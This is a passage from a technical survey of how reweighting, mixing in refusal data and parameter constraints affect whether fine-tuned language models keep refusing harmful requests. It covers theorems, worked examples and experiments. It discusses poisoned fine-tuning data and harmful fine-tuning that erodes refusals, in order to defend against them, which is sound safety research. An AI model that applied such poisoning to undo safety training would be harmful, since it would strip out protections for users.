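Log loss has no upper limit, but a developer could set one by keeping the model's probability for every token at or above one in a million. The average loss per token would then be at most 13.8, and dividing it by 13.8 would put it between 0 and 1. But in the example with 2% refusals, the margin of 0.13 for one fixed model would become about 1.8 in the original units, roughly the loss of a model that gave each correct token a probability of only 0.16.

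The alternative loss is 1 when the model fails to refuse and 0 otherwise. It depends on the model's own responses, not on the answers in the user data, so poisoned answers can't distort the estimate. Prompt-based weights are then sufficient, and the user data must contain harmful prompts but doesn't have to contain refusals. This helps only with measuring a finished model, because during training log loss still pushes the model towards the answers in the data.

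### The model already knows how to refuse

The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds use the starting model to reduce the complexity penalty, but neither these bounds nor the covariate-shift bound assumes that the starting model already refuses harmful requests. That existing tendency to refuse may be the main reason a model fine-tuned on maths refuses anything.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* reports an experiment that fits this explanation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on school maths problems mixed with 10% red-teaming data (attempts to get harmful answers). An automated judge then scored the harmfulness of its answers to 1,000 red-teaming prompts (lower is better). Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.403, and the push-pull method scored 0.074. The safe reference was drawn from the maths task, so it presumably contained no refusals. Most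 likely, the method removed many of the harmful examples and the model kept refusals it had already learned. Red-teaming data can also contain some refusals, which may have helped.

The theory can include the starting model. On harmful prompts, the fine-tuned model's failure rate is at most the starting model's failure rate plus the share of those prompts on which the two respond differently. But maths data can't limit that share, because two models can agree on every maths problem and disagree on every harmful prompt. If half of P is harmful prompts, the divergence in Ben-David's bound is therefore at least 0.5. Even if the starting model refused every harmful prompt, the bound doesn't rule out the fine-tuned model refusing none of them.

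A useful guarantee would have to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's responses to harmful prompts. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of mixing that adds a correction from safe reference examples to each training step. It proves that if the correction is large enough, a sufficiently small step reduces the loss on the selected references. For example, if the task and reference gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.3, the correction needs a multiplier above 0.3. The proof covers only one training step. A variant instead penalises departures from the starting model's output probabilities on the reference prompts. It needs harmful prompts but no written refusals, because the starting model supplies the behaviour to preserve.

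The table below applies the conditions to a reference that includes refusals of harmful prompts.

| Condition | Benign maths data | Poisoned data | After mixing in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the reference can occur in the user data | No, refusals are missing | Only if the data also contain the relevant refusals | Yes, for the kinds of refusal added |
| The same prompt has the same answers (needed for prompt-based weights) | Yes, but only because harmful prompts are absent | No | Yes with benign user data, no if harmful answers remain |
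| One model can suit both datasets (small λ) | Yes | Only if harmful answers are rare after weighting | Yes, if harmful answers are absent or rare after weighting |
| The weights are finite and moderate | Undefined for refusals | Very large if refusals are rare | Yes, with enough added refusals |
| Examples are independent draws | Roughly, apart from duplicates and repeated prompts | No, if an attacker chooses them | Unchanged for the user's examples |
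| The loss lies between 0 and 1 | No for log loss, yes for a refusal test | No for log loss, yes for a refusal test | No for log loss, yes for a refusal test |

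## Do weights change what a large network learns?

Developers reweight data to change which model training favours. In the toy case, the weights made training favour Model 2 over Model 1, but neither model could fit all three examples. Suppose there is also a Model 3 with zero loss on the recipe, the poem and the refusal. Its weighted loss is always zero, so training favours Model 3 whatever positive weights the developer chooses.

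Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. Many parameter settings then have a training loss of about zero but behave differently on other inputs. Reweighting the data can change the final model only if it changes which of these settings training reaches.

### An effect that wears off

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tested 17 weightings, multiplying the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. For each weighting, they trained nine networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and tracked the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs.

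Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share, but the effect faded, and by the end the share of dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed less, at 78%. The 82% is higher partly because it compares majority votes of nine networks, and voting removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weights seems to have affected the labels little more than changing the random starting point did.

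The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, this took more than 100 epochs, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, preserved part of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton were not satisfied with L2 regularisation as a remedy, because the strength of the penalty then determines how much the importance weights matter, and there is no obvious way to choose it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect fades and that L2 regularisation partly preserves it.

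Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton trained networks on fewer images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

### Why the effect fades under log loss

If a classifier gets an example right by a large margin m, its log loss on that example is about e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

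w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so the weight acts like a reduction of log w in the margin. For a weight of 25, this is 3.2. If the model can classify all the training examples correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by making the margins larger, and a fixed shift of 3.2 matters less and less.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* proves that when a linear classifier can classify all the training examples correctly, the direction of its parameters approaches the same limit under any positive weights within fixed bounds. This direction determines how the model classifies each input, so the weights affect only the speed of training, not the final classifier. The difference from the limit shrinks at a rate of 1/log t after t training steps, so halving the bound on it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. If the model can't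 classify all the examples correctly, the weights do affect the final solution.

### The proof for squared loss

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for a broader class of methods, including those that change the weights during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) Their simplest case is a linear model whose output for an input x is θ·x, where θ has more entries than there are training examples. The loss is ½(θ·x − y)². With weights qᵢ and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent is

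new θ = θ − η Σ qᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The proof has four steps:

1. Each update adds some multiple of each input xᵢ to θ. The weights change the multiples but not the inputs.
2. The total change in θ since the start therefore always has the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the data.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one choice of a₁, …, aₙ fits all n answers.
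4. If the training error goes to zero, θ must approach this one solution, whatever the weights were.

For example, suppose x₁ = (1, 1, 0) has answer 1, x₂ = (0, 1, 1) has answer 0, and training starts from θ = (0, 0, 0). Training can only reach parameters of the form (a, a + b, b). Fitting both answers requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3, b = −1/3 and θ = (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both answers, but training cannot reach them from this starting point with any choice of example weights.

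The argument assumes that the training error reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles at a value above zero.

### Down-weighting is not removal

Setting a weight to exactly zero breaks this condition. Suppose that in the example above an output of 1 means refusing and 0 means complying. The second training example teaches the model to comply with a harmful prompt, and the developer wants to neutralise it. The table shows the model's output for that prompt, with a learning rate of 0.1.

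| Training steps | Equal weights | Weights 0.99 and 0.01 | Second example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Down-weighting the harmful example protects the model almost as well as removing it after 30 steps, but after 3,000 steps the model has learned the harmful answer. With the example removed, training can add only multiples of x₁ to the model's parameters, so they end at (½, ½, 0) and the output for the harmful prompt stays at 0.50.

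The theory therefore predicts that removing an example can matter even when down-weighting it does not. Experiments on harmful fine-tuning can test this directly. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* drops the fifth of the user data with the lowest weights for a similar reason, because small gradients from harmful examples might add up. SEAL also drops a fifth of the data. The Bayesian Data Scheduler and Antibody use softmax weights, which are never exactly zero, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples can still make the model drift.

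Removing examples changes the final model only if the remaining data don't teach the same thing. If the dataset in the table had two copies of the harmful example, removing one would leave the end point at zero.

### From linear models to wide networks

In a very wide network, each parameter has to move only slightly to fit the data. The output is then almost a linear function of the change in the parameters:

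f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point and ∇f is the gradient, which measures how the output responds to each parameter. The gradient takes the place of the input x, so the proof for linear models still applies. After unlimited training, the difference between a reweighted network and an ordinary one shrinks as the networks get wider, at least as fast as width^(−1/4), so making them 16 times as wide halves the bound. The theorem covers fully connected networks with squared loss, a small learning rate and a particular random initialisation.

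Zhai and colleagues illustrated the linear result with six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters once with equal weights, once with importance weights, and once with group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the digit with the higher loss. In all three cases the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same point.

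They then added an L2 penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. With a weak penalty, the three methods still converged to the same parameters. With a penalty 100 times as strong, they reached different parameters, but the models no longer fit the training data. A further theorem shows that this trade-off also holds for wide networks. If the penalised model's training error falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinarily trained model by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

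The covariate-shift bound still holds in all these cases, but it gives no reason to prefer weighted training, because a model that fits every example has zero weighted loss whether or not the developer used the weights to train it.

The results for squared loss don't fully carry over to log loss, which language models use. Without a penalty, log loss drives the parameters towards infinity, and the linear approximation for wide networks no longer holds. For log loss, Zhai and colleagues therefore prove a theorem for linear models and one for wide networks with a penalty, but none for wide networks without one.

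### Why weights help early in training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the period before the effect fades. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but didn't begin to tell the rare digits apart until about step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

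They explain this with a simplified model that learns stronger patterns in the training data sooner. If the common classes are R times as frequent as the rare ones, the model takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones (about 3.2 times as long for R = 10). Suitable weights make the two times roughly equal but don't change the final solution. If refusals are rare in the user data, weights could similarly help a model learn them before training stops.

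### Does this apply to language models?

Fine-tuning usually stops long before the weights would stop mattering. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes an 11-billion-parameter language model whose developers weighted each instruction example by quality, with weights above 0 and up to 1. They trained for three epochs with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters throughout training and is similar to an L2 penalty. The theorems assume unlimited training with little or no L2 penalty.

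Language models also seldom reach zero loss in fine-tuning, because that would require memorising every answer word for word. If the same prompt occurs with two different answers, zero loss is impossible, and weights can have a permanent effect. In the earlier two-prompt example, a flexible model ends up refusing the harmful prompt 20% of the time, because the user data have four helpful answers for every refusal. If the developer gives each refusal four times the weight of a helpful answer, the model ends up refusing 50% of the time, and further training doesn't change that.

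This works only if the prompts are identical. If their wording differs slightly, the model can memorise a separate answer for each prompt. Something like this happened when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their cat and dog images the wrong label. No image appeared with both labels, so the networks could still fit the data, and the weights again had little lasting effect.

Most language-model fine-tuning uses LoRA, but that alone doesn't make loss weights effective. With 5,000 examples, an adaptor with 10 million parameters has 2,000 parameters per example, so it may be able to memorise most of them. According to earlier work reviewed in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. An 80-bit adaptor, like the ones that made the compression bounds informative, probably can't fit every example, so loss weights should matter even after long training.

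Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* that weights can change a language model over a normal fine-tuning run. They gave each example a fixed weight of exp(−loss/τ), where loss is the original model's loss on that example and τ is the median loss. An example with a loss near zero gets a weight near 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. They fine-tuned two small models on 395,000 mathematics examples and tested them on mathematics and programming.

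| Model | Programming, original model | Programming, equal weights | Programming, weighted | Mathematics, equal weights | Mathematics, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.4% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B with LoRA | 28.4% | 25.8% | 28.8% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.0% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.6% |

The weights preserved most of the programming ability that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed, with little loss in mathematics. The tests did not cover refusals. These weights also favour examples that the original model already handles well, rather than examples that resemble a safe reference.

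Sanyal and colleagues' own theory for a linear model suggests the protection is temporary. The weights slow learning in one direction, so after K steps about λ^K of the original model's behaviour remains in that direction. If λ is 0.9926, 48% remains after 100 steps but less than 0.1% after 1,000. The weighted model eventually reaches the same solution as the unweighted one, as in Zhai and colleagues' theorem.

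*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that weights had much less effect. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a tiny change in an example's weight would affect the model's behaviour, to find the group of examples that should most strengthen refusals and the group that should most weaken them. Each group made up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They then doubled the weight of a group or deleted it, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model.

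The ordinary model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means a safer model. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusals lowered the score to 0.816, and deleting the examples that should have weakened refusals lowered it to 0.825. Both drops were small, but the score should have risen. When Luo and colleagues instead kept the prompts of the refusal-strengthening examples and rewrote the answers to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.416. Rewriting the answers to encourage refusal raised it to 0.859, but the model also did much worse on a test of over-refusal.

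This experiment qualifies the prediction about removal. Deleting an example can change the final model in theory, but deleting 2.5% of a dataset may change little if the other 97.5% trains the same behaviour. A weight of 2 is also small compared with 25 in the example with 2% refusals. However, in a related test on unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues varied the size of the weights and found no consistent relation to the effect.

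Other recent work also uses weights to steer the path of training. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) chooses new weights at every step so that the next update lowers the loss on a target dataset as much as possible. *InfoSFT* (2026) weights individual tokens, favouring those with a middling probability under the model. It reports better results on mathematics, code and reasoning, and a better balance between learning and forgetting.

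The source of the weights matters too. *PriFT* (2026) compared token weights computed by the original pretrained model with weights computed by the model during fine-tuning. On medical questions, the original model's weights gave better results under every rule tested. This may be a problem for Antibody, which computes its weights from the model it is fine-tuning.

### When equal weights are already the best choice

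Weights may also fail to help for a statistical reason, regardless of how long training lasts. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning with equal weights is standard maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method is already close to optimal under covariate shift if the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes the relation between prompts and answers exactly.

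With enough examples, the model's loss on P then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where d is the number of parameters and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Ge and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using only the source data can do better than Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, apart from a constant factor.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, here the user data and the safe reference. Fisher information measures how sharply the average loss rises when a parameter moves away from its true value. A sharp rise under the user data means that those data pin the parameter down well. A sharp rise under the reference means that an error in the parameter is costly there. If each parameter affects the loss separately, the trace, Tr, is a sum over the parameters:

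Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = Σ (cost of an error under the reference) / (information per user example)

The trace is therefore large when the user data contain little information about something that matters for the reference.

In the example where refusals make up 2% of the user data and half of the reference, suppose one parameter governs how the model handles harmful prompts, another governs everything else, and each example carries one unit of information about its own parameter. The trace is then 0.50/0.98 + 0.50/0.02 = 25.5, compared with 2 if there were no shift. If the user data had no refusals, the second term would be 0.50/0, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

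Weighting doesn't help here. The trace for weighted training is also 25.5, because only refusals carry information about the first parameter and they all have the same weight. If a single parameter governed both kinds of example, weighting by the density ratio would increase the trace from 1 to 12.76 (the second moment d2) and waste most of the information in the 4,900 other examples. Ge and colleagues prove that weighting never reduces the trace when the model is well specified.

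Weights can help when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. Suppose a simple model has to refuse every prompt with the same probability. With equal weights it learns a refusal probability of 2%, however much data is added from the same source. With density-ratio weights it learns 50%, which is the best this model can do on the reference. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified cases weighted training finds the best available model and ordinary training doesn't, even with unlimited data. Their error bound for weighted training requires the weights to stay below a fixed limit, but the result for ordinary training has no such requirement.

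A flexible model can also be misspecified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, give the example of a model that can represent only smooth functions when the true function isn't smooth. They prove that when kernel ridge regression, a flexible method with an L2-type penalty, is misspecified, the weights determine which approximation it approaches. But a more flexible model can get closer to the true function, so the weights should matter less.

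Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are approximately well-specified. But their theorem doesn't cover typical fine-tuning, because it requires many examples relative to the number of parameters. Even in linear regression with little shift, the number of examples must be at least on the order of the number of parameters, and 5,000 examples are far too few for an adapter with 10 million parameters.

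The theorem also assumes covariate shift, which fails if someone has paired harmful prompts with helpful answers. A model flexible enough to represent any relation between prompts and answers will then learn the harmful relation more accurately.

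## What has been proved about language models fine-tuned with safety data?

When the user data contain no refusals, the direct remedy is to add some. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Shen and colleagues prove bounds on how this affects a model's safety and its performance on the user's task. Their bounds apply to models trained with log loss, which the covariate-shift bound doesn't cover directly. With realistic numbers, however, the safety bound is too weak to rule anything out.

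### A stand-in for the original safety data

Companies rarely publish the data behind a model's safety training. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later needs a stand-in, meaning other safety data that resemble the original. Chen and colleagues study training that minimises

task loss + λ · safety loss

The task loss is the average log loss on the user data, the safety loss is the average log loss on the stand-in, and λ is the weight on the safety loss. If a developer simply mixes the two datasets so that a share r of the mixture is safety data, then λ = r/(1 − r). A share of 10% gives λ = 1/9, and a share of 50% gives λ = 1.

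This is mixing, not reweighting, so the stand-in provides the support that reweighting lacks, at least for the kinds of refusal it contains.

The original safety data take the place of the safe reference P. The quantity to bound is the safety gap:

safety gap = model's average loss on the original safety data − lowest possible average loss on those data

The loss is summed over the tokens in an answer, not averaged. Suppose the safety data always pair one harmful prompt with the same refusal, and the fine-tuned model gives that refusal a probability of 0.8. The gap on this prompt is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. In general, the gap is the average KL divergence of the original safety answers from the model's answers, so it is zero only if the two match.

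### The bound on the safety gap

Chen and colleagues state their first theorem without its constants. Their proof gives

safety gap ≤ 2C_p/λ + 4C_p · (prompt mismatch + answer mismatch) + KL

Here C_p is the largest absolute value that an answer's log probability can have. The prompt mismatch is the total variation distance between the distributions of stand-in and original prompts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. The answer mismatch is the same distance between the two datasets' answers to a prompt, averaged over the original prompts. The last term is the KL divergence of the original answers from the stand-in answers, also averaged over the original prompts.

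The proof gets from the model's loss on the original data to the lowest possible loss on those data in three steps:

1. Compare the model's loss on the original data with its loss on the stand-in. The model is the same, so only the data can make a difference, which is at most 2C_p times the sum of the two mismatches.
2. Compare the model's loss on the stand-in with the lowest possible loss there. Training chose this model over one that fits the stand-in perfectly, so any extra safety loss, multiplied by λ, must have bought an equal or larger reduction in task loss. The proof allows a reduction of at most 2C_p, so the extra safety loss is at most 2C_p/λ.
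3. Compare the lowest possible loss on the stand-in with the lowest possible loss on the original data. This adds the mismatches again, and the KL term.

λ enters only in the second step. If the stand-in has the same distribution as the original data, the other terms are zero and the bound shrinks towards zero as λ grows. Otherwise part of the bound remains however large λ is.

The theorem does not account for sample size. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss over the full distributions, but a developer may have only a few hundred safety examples. A guarantee for a finite dataset would also need something like the complexity penalty in the covariate-shift bound, and that bound was vacuous for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

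### How large is the bound?

The stated assumption is that the log probability of an answer never exceeds C_p. Every language model satisfies this with C_p = 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound would then lose its first two terms and no longer depend on λ. The proof actually needs every answer to have a probability of at least e^(−C_p).

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model never gives a token a probability below 1 in 10,000. Then C_p is 100 · log(10,000), or about 921 nats. With 10% safety data, the first term, 2C_p/λ, is 2 × 921 × 9, or about 16,600 nats. The bound is then vacuous, because the assumption about token probabilities already limits the loss on any answer to 921 nats. The first term is below that limit only when λ is above 2, which means that more than two thirds of the mixture is safety data. It is below 2 nats only when safety data makes up 99.9% of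 the mixture. Log loss is never negative, so the proof could use C_p/λ instead, but halving the term changes little.

The mismatch terms are also large. A prompt mismatch of just 1% adds about 37 nats.

The bound's dependence on λ can still be roughly right when the two datasets conflict. Suppose 10% of the user data is one harmful prompt with a helpful answer, and the safety data contains only that prompt with a refusal. A fully flexible model then refuses with probability λ/(0.1 + λ), and its safety gap is log(1 + 0.1/λ). With 10% safety data, it refuses 53% of the time and the gap is 0.64 nats. With 30%, it refuses 81% of the time and the gap is 0.21 nats. The gap falls as λ grows, but it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the bound.

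### What the safety data cost the user's task

The second theorem limits how far the task loss can rise above its lowest possible value:

extra task loss ≤ λ · Σ (prompt's share of the stand-in) · KL(stand-in answers, task answers)

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. For example, suppose 5% of the stand-in's examples have prompts that also occur in the task data. Each of these prompts has one fixed refusal and one fixed answer, and the refusal appears 90% of the time in the stand-in and 10% of the time in the task data. The KL divergence is then 1.76 nats, so the extra task loss is at most 0.01 nats with 10% safety data and 0.04 nats with 30%.

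If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, so the safety data do not reduce performance on the task. The proof compares the trained model with a hybrid that uses the task dataset's answers for task prompts and the stand-in answers for all others. This requires a single model that can represent both datasets' answers, but Chen and colleagues assume only that their family of models can represent each dataset's answers separately.

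If such a hybrid exists and the datasets share no prompts, the 1/λ term in the first theorem is also unnecessary. The hybrid has the lowest possible loss on both datasets, so any model that minimises the combined loss must match it on both, for any positive λ. In this ideal case, 1% safety data would work as well as 50%. Example weights likewise stop mattering when one model can fit every example.

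Small models may not have enough capacity to learn new data and retain what they learned earlier. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a similar penalty on "replay" data, which represent what a model learned earlier. They fine-tuned small English-language models on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One with 6 million parameters, pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Marek and colleagues argue that the second model had almost no spare capacity.

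### Staying close to the original parameters

Chen and colleagues also consider fine-tuning without any safety data, in which the parameters must stay within a distance ε of the original model's. If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in this region, then

safety gap ≤ original model's safety gap + L · ε

The hard part is finding L, which has to cover the most sensitive direction. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that the original model matches the safety data exactly. Near the original parameters, the safety gap is then about half the curvature times the squared distance from them. A step of length 0.01 widens the safety gap by 0.5 nats in a direction with curvature 10,000, but by only 0.00005 nats in a direction with curvature 1.

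Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can bend towards a small set of sensitive directions even if it starts out at right angles to them, whereas a random step in a model with billions of parameters would mostly miss them. Under the conditions of their proof, the safety loss early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

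The companion theorem of Chen and colleagues guarantees a certain improvement on the task, but it needs the further condition that ε is at least as large as the fixed length of the gradient step in the proof. If ε is zero, for example, the model can't change, so it can't improve.

### From a safety gap to a refusal rate

A bound on the safety gap is a guarantee of type (b), about loss. To turn it into one of type (c), about refusals, let p be the probability of a refusal in the safety data and q its probability under the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is at least the divergence between the yes-or-no outcomes "refuses" and "doesn't refuse". *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this kind of reduction to prove several inequalities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*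 (2025) also gives for yes-or-no outcomes, then leads to

|p − q| ≤ √(safety gap / 2)

If the gap is 0.02 nats per answer, the probability of refusing, or of any other outcome, can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the inequality does not limit the change. The same limits apply to the average refusal rate over many prompts.

*On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the change to √(1 − e^(−gap)) and is tighter when the gap exceeds 1.594 nats. At 2 nats, it still limits the change to 93 percentage points. If every response in the safety data is a refusal, a direct calculation gives an even tighter limit, because the model's refusal rate must be at least e^(−gap).

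| Safety gap, nats per answer | Largest change under Pinsker's inequality | Lowest refusal rate if the safety data always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 98% |
| 0.2 | 32 points | 82% |
| 1 | 71 points | 37% |
| 2 | No limit | 14% |
| 10 | No limit | 0.005% |

A useful guarantee would therefore have to keep the gap well below 1 nat. A gap of 0.02 nats over a 100-token answer is 0.0002 nats per token, which would be hard to see on an ordinary loss curve.

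Measurements on real models show how small a damaging gap can be. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of five models that write code reduced the probability that an answer opens with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. If only the opening changed, and changed equally on every prompt, the gap would be only about 0.7 to 3 nats per answer.

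The limits in the table apply when the model samples its answers at random. If it always outputs its most likely token, it can switch from always refusing to always complying when the probability of a refusal opening falls from 0.52 to 0.42, a change of about 0.02 nats.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on the average increase in safety loss still allows large increases on some prompts. If the average gap is 0.02 nats, one prompt in 1,000 could have a gap of 20 nats, which makes a refusal almost impossible. The average does limit how common large gaps can be, because no gap can be negative. With an average of 0.02 nats, at most 2.9% of prompts can have a gap above 0.69 nats, the point at which a model that should always refuse may do so only half the time.

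Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of bad cases directly. In their main experiments, they aim to train the model so that its loss increases by less than 0.1 nats on at least 95% of the safety examples. The limit still applies to the probability that the model assigns to the written answers, not to the answers it generates.

### Experiments without refusals

Chen and colleagues tested their theorems on the base Llama-2-7B model, which has had no safety training. They first trained it on Orca, a collection of general instructions, such as summarisation and reasoning tasks, with answers written by GPT-4. Orca served as the "alignment" data, so the experiments measured how well the model retained general instruction-following and did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

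The next stage was LoRA fine-tuning on other datasets, with a stand-in for Orca mixed in. At every positive λ, the loss on Orca was lowest when the stand-in was Orca itself, higher with Alpaca-GPT-4, and highest with Alpaca. Alpaca-GPT-4 and Alpaca have the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in the first and an older OpenAI model wrote those in the second. The comparison therefore supports the answer-mismatch term quite directly.

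The experiment on the trade-off used Orca as its own stand-in and tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, equivalent to about 9% to 47% safety data. A larger λ lowered the loss on Orca and raised the loss on the task, which is consistent with the theorems. The task loss rose less for a dataset of code changes, whose prompts look nothing like Orca's, than for Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. This difference is weaker evidence for the second theorem, because its bound depends only on prompts that are exactly the same in both datasets. Alpaca and Orca could share style and topics but hardly any prompts, and the bound would then be close to zero for both tasks.

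In the experiments, penalising the distance from the original parameters could keep the loss on Orca low, but the model then learned less of the new task than it did with mixing.

All these losses come from samples of 20,000 training examples. The lowest possible loss is unknown, so Chen and colleagues used the loss of a model trained on the relevant dataset alone in its place. The results show how the losses change with λ and the choice of data, but they can't confirm the size of the bound.

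### When more safety data led to more harmful answers

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) applied the same bound to real safety data. Their method asks a safety-trained model to write the kind of requests it would refuse, on 38 topics such as theft and self-harm, and then to answer them. The safety classifier WildGuard checks the answers. If it flags one as unsafe, the model receives the request again with an instruction to refuse, and the new answer replaces the old one. In most of their tests, the resulting examples protected models better than two public safety datasets did.

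Under this bound, the safety gap should be small if the generated examples resemble the original safety data and λ is large enough. Increasing the share of safety data from 10% to 30% raises λ from 0.11 to 0.43, so the 1/λ term falls by almost three quarters.

Fang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with different proportions of safety data. They measured how often WildGuard classified the model's answers as unsafe on WildJailbreak, a benchmark that includes prompts designed to get around safety training. The rate was 10.50% for the original model and 22.88% after fine-tuning without safety data. It was 0.86% with 10% safety data but rose to 8.07% with 30%. On a harder maths dataset, the rate also rose, from 0.62% with 10% safety data to 4.54% with 30%.

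The first 10% of safety data helped, which is consistent with the bound, but adding more made the result worse. Random variation probably doesn't explain this. In the main experiments with 10% safety data, three runs of Llama 3 on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks. The reduction in maths data doesn't explain it either. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the model saw fewer of the maths problems that had weakened its safety, which should have made it safer.

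The result doesn't contradict the theorem. An upper bound can fall while the true value rises, especially when the bound is thousands of nats too high. The theorem is also about loss on the original safety data, while the experiment counted harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. *GR-SAP* does not report the safety loss at different shares, so that loss may have fallen as predicted. *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes the related point that, in continued pretraining, loss on replay data reveals lost abilities only to the extent that the data represent those abilities.

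In other experiments, training on safety data made some models safer and others less safe. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, and models became safer as the proportion of safety data rose. Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on safe answers from BeaverTails alone, which corresponds to an extremely large λ. They measured the share of harmful prompts for which a classifier gave the model's answer a harm probability above 0.4. This share fell from 43% to 35% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but rose from 43% to 55% for a larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A large λ pulls a model towards the answers in the safety data, which can be worse than the answers it already gave.

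Fang and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that too much added data introduces noise and blurs the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. Their data come from the model itself, which should limit the mismatch, but the rewritten refusals are not the answers it first gave. When Marek and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a hardware description language, ordinary training on another model's pretraining data increased forgetting. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same data nearly eliminated forgetting. Replay data can therefore do harm when the model has to learn their exact wording.

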